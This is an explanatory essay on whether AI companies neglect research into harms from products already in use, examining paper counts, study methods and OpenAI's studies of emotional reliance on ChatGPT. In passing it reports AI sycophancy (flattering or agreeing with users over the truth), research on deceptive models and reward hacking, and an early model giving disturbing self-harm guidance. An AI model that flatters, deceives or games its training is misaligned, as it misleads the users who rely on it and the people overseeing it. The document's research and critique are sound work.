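# AI company research on harms from products already in use, and the charge that it is neglected

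## What the charge of neglect says and how it could be tested

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft build large AI models, sell access to them through chatbots and other products, and publish research on how to make them safe. Critics argue that too much of this research concerns models that do not exist yet, and too little concerns the people who use current ones. For example, they say, a company tests whether a future model might deceive its makers but has not measured how months of daily use affect a lonely customer.

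Both halves of that sentence have some basis. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which Anthropic researchers published in August 2026, reports that AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception. The best-known company-backed evidence about effects on customers is a four-week trial that OpenAI funded and ran with the MIT Media Lab, and which 981 people completed. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries came from two psychologists, Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, rather than from an AI company. Moen (2026) describes both studies in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence page for a wellbeing app. A company may have run a longer study and kept it private, which would be a different failing from never having studied the question.

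The fullest statement of the charge comes from the AI Disclosures Project, a group at the Social Science Research Council. Its paper *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says that company laboratories "severely neglect" the risks that appear once a product is in use, and counts only 4% of company papers as addressing high-risk uses. The journal version (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift away from these risks to commercial imperatives and to concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* complains more mildly that most effort goes into making models "safe" to deploy and that surprisingly little data exists on what happens afterwards.

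Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute put the charge more harshly in connection with an October 2026 conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on AI's psychological effects. She said that "not even the companies building it understand the psychological damage" their products can cause, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). The Institute is best known for warning about extreme risks from advanced AI, so one can make the complaint about present products without thinking that future risks are a distraction.

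### Work before and after release

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers do most of this work before a model's release, by training the model and testing how it behaves, and it makes up most of what Strauss and colleagues call pre-deployment research. Some of the work is motivated by frontier risk, the large-scale danger that people expect from the most capable present or future models, such as loss of human control.

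Deployment-stage harm arises when people use a released product, and a laboratory test can miss it. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model's output varies a great deal with the prompt and the setting, and that outside developers who reach a model through its programming interface may not get the safeguards built into the company's own app. They also point out that some effects build up only with repeated use. For example, a test of one conversation cannot detect dependence that takes three months to form.

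The two kinds of work overlap, though. Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Researchers can measure it in the laboratory and train models to do it less before release, which benefits customers if the improvement lasts in deployment. This work addresses both alignment and a product harm, so a method that assigns each paper to a single category will miscount. But laboratory improvements may not carry over to deployment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges in its limitations section that its tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment.

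After release, other people take over much of the work. Trust and safety is the company function that writes usage rules, detects violations and acts on accounts. Some companies also run usage studies, which analyse real conversations or accounts to learn how people use a product. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* lists information such a study could make public, including a breakdown by place and type of use, and total time spent chatting.

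A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known limits. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the results in these documents instead of running their own tests. They may therefore never consider a harm that the card leaves out.

### Four accusations under one word

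"Neglect" can mean that companies do not study the harms of their products, that they study them but keep the results private, that they publish the results but change nothing, or that they act only when forced. Critics often fail to distinguish these claims, which require different evidence. The claims cannot all be true of the same harm at the same company, because a company cannot withhold the results of a study it has not done.

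One serious study is enough to refute the literal claim that companies do not study product harms. OpenAI's four-week trial does this for emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to the point that it may damage a person's life. A critic can still argue that the studies are too few, too short, or aimed at the wrong questions. To support that, the critic would need a good view of a company's whole research effort, or testimony from staff that nobody had the job. A lack of published studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published literature would look the same if companies did the research and kept it secret.

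Secrecy is hard to prove from outside. The evidence tends to come from leaked files, court-ordered disclosures or former employees. Companies do have a clear motive for it, though. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed logs can reveal bias or manipulative behaviour, which no firm wants to advertise while it faces lawsuits and competitors. Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models. One interviewee, discussing environmental impact, said that companies do not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything". This is a single remark, and it concerns carbon emissions rather than harms such as loneliness, but the incentive would work the same way.

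A company could answer the suspicion that it hides unfavorable findings by letting an outsider compare its list of internal studies with its list of publications. Without that comparison, unflattering disclosures are still some evidence against the suspicion. On 27 October 2025, for example, OpenAI published an estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which a company intent on hiding everything would probably not have released.

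The evidence that a company acted on a finding, rather than only disclosing it, is whether it changed the model or the product and whether it added a test that new models must pass before release. In 2025, OpenAI shipped a ChatGPT update that agreed with users too readily. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) quotes OpenAI's later admission that its research on emotional reliance had not "yet become part of the deployment process". This is about as direct as evidence for the charge gets, at least for that harm at that time.

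To refute the charge, the company would have to show a dated change that followed from the research, and then figures showing that the harm fell. An announcement alone would not be enough. The October 2025 estimates came with a description of new safeguards. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* records that a day later the New York Times ran a critical opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety-related research projects at OpenAI until late 2024.

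The accusation that companies act only under pressure is about their motives and the order of events. The most quotable support for it comes from an interviewee at a for-profit developer, who told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations of social impact often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Work that began before any lawsuit, press investigation or draft law would count against the accusation. But by 2025 companies faced some pressure nearly all the time, so almost any measure follows some complaint. The relevant date is also when the work started, not when it was published, since a large study takes months to plan.

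The accusations have different remedies, so it matters which one is true. More research funding would not make a company release a study it has withheld, and a disclosure law would not make it act on findings it already publishes. If companies do respond to pressure, then lawsuits and regulation are already working to some degree, and the complaint is that people have to wait for them.

### Neglected compared with what

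Whether there are too few studies depends on the baseline they are compared with, and critics who charge neglect do not always say which baseline they have in mind.

Universities are a convenient comparison because their papers are public. The companies do not look especially bad next to them, since the 4% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies compares with 6% for university papers. This could mean that companies are roughly normal, or that the whole field neglects the same research.

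Reuel and colleagues found a far wider gap with a different method. They graded 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources that were mostly independent, on how much detail each gave about seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. A grade of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, since the outside papers came from searches for evaluations of those topics, while a developer's general report got a zero for each topic it skipped. The grades also measure how fully a source reports a test, not how good the test was, and the seven topics don't include loneliness or dependence.

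A second possible baseline is the size of the harm. People who set priorities among causes use the term neglectedness for how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, and treat it as a reason to work on the problem. By this standard, a company could do more of this research than any university and still do far too little, because a harm that reaches a tiny share of ChatGPT's users can still reach a great many people. The size of the harm is mostly unknown. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 documents, concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, yet does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Without that information, neither critics nor companies can show whether the effort is adequate.

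A more direct measure of priorities than either would be how much a company spends on studying harm to its users, compared with alignment or building its next product. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure. Two of the items cover information close to what this comparison needs, namely how a company divides its computing power among teams and how it organises its staff. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Training compute and the use and impact of products after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

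Without budget figures, people rely on conflicting testimony. According to Fortune (2025), Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes another critic, Dai, who says that alignment work in companies often becomes "product development in disguise" and makes little progress on long-term harms. Other critics make the opposite complaint, that concern for the future has taken resources from work on present users. Both sides could be right if most of the money goes to making models more capable and selling them. Comparing only the money spent on alignment and on user harm would then mean comparing two small budgets.

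Strauss and colleagues list company records that outsiders lack: logs of conversations across the user population, internal reports of safety incidents, the data used to shape the model's behaviour, and the company's own measurements. Outsiders can follow people for a year, as Folk and Dunn did, but they cannot match a person's decline to a particular version of the model. They also cannot run an A/B test inside the product, such as giving some users a version that discourages very long sessions and comparing them with the rest. Only the company, or researchers it lets in, can study questions that need this kind of access.

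This seems the fairest baseline for the charge, because only the companies can supply what it requires. They could meet it without reading everyone's private conversations. According to Partnership on AI's 2026 report, companies that host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy.

### What published papers leave out

Much of the argument rests on published papers because they are what outsiders can count, but they are an incomplete measure of research. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites in their count but left out system cards. They acknowledge that companies also revise models in response to user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Such work may never appear in a paper. They also cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive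 reasons, which would shrink the public record on every subject. A count also gives a year-long trial with thousands of people the same weight as a short paper on a new test. Finally, papers can make a company look better than it should, because publishing them doesn't commit it to any action.

The companies generally answer that much product safety work is handled by trust and safety teams and appears in blog posts, system cards and usage reports rather than in academic papers. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes four stages of safety work, from a model's initial training to monitoring after release, and lists academic publications as one of several outlets, alongside reports on enforcement and malicious use. It also describes measures such as sending conversations that show acute distress to models meant to handle them better, and alerting parents to possible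 signs of self-harm in a teenager.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who only counts papers, but it is weaker as a reply about results, because a list of activities does not show how many people work on them or how well they succeed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Trust and safety work is also poorly suited to some harms, because it developed around people who break rules. Strauss and colleagues complain that company disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious use. A lonely customer who talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening has broken no rule, so a system built to detect violations and emergencies would miss that person unless they showed signs of acute distress.

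## What counts of company safety papers show

The critics' best figure comes from Strauss and colleagues, who calculated that 4% of company papers address high-risk uses. The arithmetic is correct, but it is less obvious what the figure measures, and it is a poorer guide to OpenAI or Anthropic than it sounds.

### How Strauss and colleagues counted

The count covers January 2020 to March 2025 and compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, which Strauss and colleagues searched for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they also scraped the research pages of Anthropic and OpenAI. The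 final set had 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and the like.

To pick out the safety papers, they first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list, which ran from "safety" and "bias" to "testing" and "control". That removed about half. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each remaining paper really concerned safety or reliability, and 1,178 survived. The model also had to put each of these into exactly one of eight categories:

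- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- post-deployment risks and model traits
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability (working out what happens inside a model)
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Strauss and colleagues got the 4% figure from a keyword search separate from this sorting. They searched all the generative AI papers for risky settings, such as medicine and finance, and risky behaviour, such as persuasion.

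Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, and counting a paper in full for each institution would inflate the totals. The count therefore uses fractional authorship, which credits each institution with a fraction of the paper equal to its share of the authors. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of the citations. After this adjustment, the companies have 1,527 papers and the universities have 3,578.

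Fractional authorship, which gives each author of a paper equal weight, is sensible for most computer science but somewhat undercounts company research on users. If a company researcher leads a study with nine academics, the company is credited with a tenth of a paper. It gets no credit for a study that it pays for and outsiders write. Research on loneliness or dependence often needs outside psychologists, so the method probably gives companies less credit for this work than for a new training technique.

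For the 2026 journal version, Strauss and colleagues kept the preprint's period, institutions and totals of 9,439 and 1,178. In the abstract, they changed some labels, such as "safety" to "AI risk", and left out the 4% figure. The preprint has the detailed figures.

### Companies against universities

Of the companies' 1,527 papers, 67 (4.4%) touch on a high-risk area, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6.1%). At the university rate, the companies would have had about 93 such papers, or 26 more over five and a quarter years. That gap of roughly one paper per company per year seems too small to justify the phrase "severely neglect", at least if universities are the standard.

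The breakdown by area is more informative than the total. The company and university percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers. The last column shows the share of each area's papers, from both groups combined, that were also in the safety set.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | In the safety set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
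| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Behavioural | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Commercial | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

(The columns add up to 70 and 220 rather than 67 and 217, probably because a few papers match more than one area.)

The companies' whole deficit is in medicine and misinformation. At university rates, they would have published about 23 papers in each area, but they published nine on medicine and eight on misinformation. Without those two areas, the companies' share is slightly higher than the universities', at 3.5% of papers against 3.2%. This is mostly because they publish twice as large a share on accuracy, which covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors.

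The medical gap may exist because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington all have medical schools, whose researchers routinely write about hospitals and clinicians. The misinformation gap has no obvious explanation of this kind.

Behavioural topics, which include sycophancy, persuasion and addictive design, make up about 0.4% of both company and university output. That is six company papers and 16 university papers, and Strauss and colleagues report that none of them covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. A critic can fairly conclude that hardly anyone at these eleven institutions was publishing on those harms before the spring of 2025, but the figures give little reason to think the companies were worse than the universities.

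The critic can reply that universities take their lead from companies. Company papers in the sample average 78 citations and university papers 22. The companies' six behavioural papers have 581 citations in total, against 198 for the universities' 16. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that academic researchers in this field largely follow industry, which has the money and computing power and hires away much of the talent. If so, the two groups' similar rates do little to excuse the companies, which may have set both rates. But Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their account of causes rests heavily on their own perception, and citations alone cannot settle the question. By the same reasoning, a much-cited paper on sycophancy should have drawn academics towards the subject.

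A bigger problem with reading the 4% as a verdict on "the companies" is that most of the papers are Google's. Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, has 969 of the 1,527, and Microsoft has 369. OpenAI has 64, or about one in 24, Meta also has 64, and Anthropic has 62. Strauss and colleagues note that they probably undercount company research because they did not scrape Meta's website. They also do not break the 67 high-risk papers down by company, so the figure is almost no help in judging whether OpenAI neglects the users of ChatGPT.

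### What the 4% is a share of

The AI Disclosures Project misquoted its own 4% figure in its blog summary, which said that "96% of corporate 'safety' outputs" stop at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. The 96% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, so it would include a paper on making a transformer run faster, which is unrelated to safety. The companies' safety papers number only 255 after the adjustment for authorship.

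Strauss and colleagues don't report what share of those 255 papers concerns high-risk areas, but applying the last column of the table to each group's papers gives an estimate of about 32 company papers, or 12% of the companies' safety research, and about 82 university papers, or 19% of theirs. The estimate is rough because the column pools the two groups. The companies' share is still about a third lower than the universities', much as it is on the other base, but 12% looks far less dismal than 4%.

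By this measure, safety research overall also makes up a larger share of company papers than of university papers. Strauss and colleagues give the figures in a footnote as 16% and 12%. This counts against using the study to argue that companies don't care about safety, though it is consistent with the narrower charge that they care about the wrong kind.

The preprint lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers under "All Generative AI", which makes 8,261. The total of 9,439 is higher by 1,178, the number of safety papers. The "all" row is probably mislabelled and leaves out the safety papers, because the 16% and 12% make sense only with the larger totals. If the safety papers were instead counted twice, the high-risk shares would be about 5% and 7%. The argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right, but people who quote the number to the percentage point should know that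 it is uncertain.

### Too many papers and too few

The keyword search both overcounts and undercounts research on harm. It counts any paper whose abstract contains the word "financial" or "hospital", even if the paper has nothing to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were also in the safety set, and most of the rest presumably describe uses of language models in those fields. For example, a paper on summarising market news with a language model would raise a company's score for studying high-risk deployment.

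The count also misses relevant papers. The search terms for behaviour were variants of "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking". An abstract about self-harm, companionship, emotional reliance or lonely people who confide in a chatbot would not match unless it used one of those terms. Papers on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly, do match, although it is mainly an alignment topic. With only six company papers in the behaviour row, two or three missing studies would change the result a great deal.

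Strauss and colleagues ran the behavioural search because the sorting into eight categories had gone wrong. Their definition of the post-deployment category mentions sycophancy, but the language model filed several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them well cited, under alignment and other headings. One sycophancy paper they discuss, a 2023 Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues, found that people, and the models that stand in for them during training, sometimes rate a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. The study is about how ordinary training produces a fault that customers later encounter, and a single category label doesn't show that connection.

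The testing category has a similar problem. Strauss and colleagues treat testing and evaluation as mostly pre-deployment work. When they had two language models examine those papers more closely, the models classified between 15% and 35% as dealing substantively with what happens after release, with little difference between companies and universities. Most of the papers would still be pre-deployment work, but the range is wide for a category so important to the argument, and it came from the same sort of automated reading that misfiled the sycophancy papers. The preprint is also inconsistent about which OpenAI model did the original sorting, naming three in different places, and Strauss and colleagues describe no check of the labels against human readers.

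Some safety work seldom becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, two of them about screening adverts on Google. Every large chatbot company moderates and filters, so the near-absence of papers is a poor measure of how much of this work they do. It does limit what outsiders can learn, which is the complaint that Strauss and colleagues press hardest and have the best evidence for.

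They also claim that companies now pay less attention to deployment-stage issues. Their example is research on bias, which in their sample now comes mainly from universities. They report that companies gave low priority throughout to the harms in their post-deployment category, such as addictiveness and manipulation. By this count, companies never had much research on dependence to abandon. The data stop in March 2025, just as OpenAI began to publish studies of how ChatGPT affects its users emotionally.

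### An earlier count of three companies

Strauss and colleagues reused part of a dataset from Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the paper that presented it, covers 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, far fewer than Strauss and colleagues counted. People sorted the papers, using a language model only as a check.

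The count of company safety papers by Delaney and colleagues is not evidence that companies neglect their users, because it leaves out most research on harms to users. It covers research on "safe AI development", which they define as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They treat the risks of systems already in use as a separate topic, so they would not have counted a study of dependence on ChatGPT.

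The count is more useful for testing the other half of the charge, that companies spend their effort on models that do not exist yet. The 80 papers fell into nine categories:

- 31 on better ways to train models with human feedback
- 19 on interpretability
- 10 on robustness, meaning good behaviour on unusual inputs
- 9 on tests for dangerous capabilities
- 3 on power-seeking
- 3 on honesty
- 2 on designs meant to be safe from the start
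- 2 on making models forget dangerous skills
- 1 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study them

Delaney and colleagues also prepared categories for interactions between AI systems and for controlling models that may be working against their makers, but they found no papers in either.

By mid-2024, AI companies' published safety research leaned towards work that helps with future models and also helps sell current ones, which does not look much like a preoccupation with rogue machines. Much of the work on human feedback is meant for future systems, since it studies how people can supervise a model whose answers they cannot judge. But the basic method also makes present chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult people, and Delaney and colleagues list usefulness to the product among the reasons a company might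 pursue it. People worried about loss of control also had grounds for complaint, because Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems and inherently safe designs to move slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for it.

This count is valuable as history, but it covers 80 papers and is more than two years old. The counting was also easy to get wrong. Delaney and colleagues at first left out relevant papers because of a fault in the code, and they issued a corrected version in September 2024. Strauss and colleagues thanked a reader for spotting an error in their first draft.

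### Counts that extend through 2025

Later counts include far more papers, but they cover the whole research field and do not separate company authors from everyone else. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, does compare companies, but only by the share of their publications that concerns safety at all. A company could do well on that measure without publishing a single study of its customers.

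The most relevant field-wide count is by Chalkidis and Søgaard, who searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine learning and language conferences from 2022 to 2025. For 2025, they found more than 2,000 papers on AI safety among about 18,000. Ten concerned cognitive or mental health. They found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving the task to AI.

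The keywords were also narrow, and there were too many papers to check the matches by hand. If the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true figure for 2025 would be 100, which is still under 0.6% of the pool. The search didn't cover the journals where psychologists publish, so the finding applies only to computer scientists, but they are the ones who build and train the models.

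Unlike Strauss and colleagues, Chalkidis and Søgaard also looked at the companies' own documents. They collected technical reports, system cards and similar material for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, and searched them for a range of safety topics. This time they checked by hand whether each keyword appeared in the relevant sense. The documents covered discrimination and harmful content from the early releases on, and covered cyberattacks and weapons more over the last two years of the period. They described effects on users' minds, such as addiction and lost skills, as "distinctly underplayed".

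This weakens the companies' defence that the work is in the system cards. Merely discussing a topic was enough to count, and the companies still did poorly. The search cannot show what they studied but left out of the documents, and it ends before the 2026 system cards.

Some of the explanations that Chalkidis and Søgaard offer are innocent. They point out that people can usually identify violent or sexual content in the text or image itself, and that researchers have worked hard on datasets and benchmarks for problems such as toxic language. Dependence is harder to spot early, and measuring it may mean following a user across many conversations. Researchers who need to publish tend to choose problems they can finish. The two also think that companies have no evident financial reason to encourage people to use a chatbot less, and both explanations could easily be true.

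In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) mainly examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, but they also measured what kind of evidence safety papers use. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Of these papers, 94% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use.

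These percentages are low partly because of how safety was defined. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition in the companies' own policies on frontier risk, which centres on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and counted research on discrimination or privacy as ethics. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 4.8% used evidence from deployed systems, a higher share than among the safety papers. Across both groups, the share was about 220 of 6,408 papers, or 3.4%, which is a fairer figure for research on harm from AI in general but still very low.

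Silva and Oduro's labels deserve somewhat more trust than those of Strauss and colleagues. A second language model reclassified samples, and a human reader reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed, siding with the original label 73% of the time. The study's data also give mixed evidence on whether attention to present harms has faded. Safety grew from 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, but at the machine learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

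*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) shows how much a count of safety papers depends on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences and sorted them by vocabulary. They classed 2,874 as pure safety and 2,959 as pure ethics, while the remaining 609 used the terms of both. A count restricted to "safety" would therefore omit nearly half of the literature on what can go wrong with AI, and allowing only one label per paper would misdescribe roughly another tenth. Since 83% of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community, a company that hires mainly from the safety side may simply employ few people who know how to study users.

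None of this gives a figure for company papers published after March 2025. The 4% figure would also rise slowly if companies began publishing more research on these harms. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published ten more studies of harm to their users within the period, written entirely by their own staff, the company rate would have risen from 4.4% to 5.0%.

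## Studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT and Claude

In March 2025, OpenAI published its first studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. Some of its staff had by then known for more than four years that people could become attached to its models.

### The Replika warning

Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend, was one of the products that outside developers built on OpenAI's language model in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes users' attachment to the app. Many fell in love with their chatbots, according to Replika's head of AI at the time. When the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their chatbots to manage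 depression or suicidal tendencies.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. Staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

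She said this in 2025, after several deaths and lawsuits, so hindsight may have made her remark more pointed. But the debate and the policy change happened at the time, which is good evidence that people inside OpenAI knew about the problem before the company had its own chatbot. The new rule addressed only part of the problem, because banning sexual content does not help people who depend on a chatbot for other kinds of conversation.

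OpenAI didn't study its users' emotional well-being until 2024, when it introduced Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Outside testers thanked the new voice more often than the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers began a joint project with the MIT Media Lab. The work seems to have been prompted by what the company saw in its own product rather than by a lawsuit or a draft law. If so, it counts against the accusation that companies do such research only when forced. But ChatGPT had already been public for nearly two years, which makes the delay harder to defend.

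### The survey and the automated analysis

One of the project's two papers, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode with a control group of randomly sampled voice users. Power users had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study.

A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way. The survey may have missed some of the people who talked to ChatGPT most, because responding was voluntary and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first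 available only on phones.

To study the conversations themselves, the researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which prompts a language model to look for one sign of emotional involvement, such as loneliness or the chatbot calling the user "honey". They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. Every sign was more common among power users than in the control group. The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who wrote or spoke mainly in English. For a given sign, most of these users had it in almost none of their conversations, but a small number had it in more than half. Over time, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, though for a few users they became more common.

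OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, lists as its first finding that emotional engagement is "rare in real-world usage". This is a fair description of the conversations, but an average over all of them hides the few people whose use is mostly emotional, who are the most likely to become dependent. OpenAI also described the analysis as covering "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The paper reports about 36 million classifications of some 3 million conversations, so the 40 million figure is probably a count of labels rather than conversations.

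### The month-long trial

The other paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports the randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The trial had nine arms, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. ChatGPT communicated by text, in a neutral, professional voice, or in a more expressive and engaging voice. Within each group, some people received a personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. The rest talked about whatever they liked. Each arm ended with about 109 people, who filled in questionnaires on four outcomes.

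| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | People who used ChatGPT longer each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | Ended lonelier |
| Socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | Became more dependent |
| Problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life) | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | Reported more of it |

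Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either the engaging or the neutral voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although the researchers had suspected that a humanlike voice would draw people in emotionally. These advantages shrank with longer daily use, and long sessions with the neutral voice were associated with less socialising and more problematic use than long sessions of typing. The engaging voice did not produce worse outcomes overall than the neutral one.

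The voices also affected how long people talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. If a pleasant voice does harm mainly by keeping people talking, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time would hide most of that harm.

At average levels of use, people who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

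In the trial's most consistent finding, people who used ChatGPT longer had worse results on all four outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level. The link was modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

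### Why the link with heavy use does not prove harm

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, that person might become lonelier and also turn to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps with people who were lonely all along, but not with changes during the month. People with less social contact at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more. Loneliness could also lead people to the chatbot, which could then make them lonelier.

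The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a no-chatbot group among the things they would do differently.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the academics Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who took the longer break became less lonely than the others and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they resumed using AI. The effect was small, the result for the break itself was only a little below the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they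 were in. Because the breaks were randomly assigned, the trial is still better evidence of cause than the correlation in OpenAI's trial. It also suggests that emotional conversations may be only part of the problem, since 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI.

The longer-term evidence on products built for companionship is still correlational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters and companions, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and a survey cannot show whether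 the chatbot replaced time with friends or users turned to it because they already lacked company.

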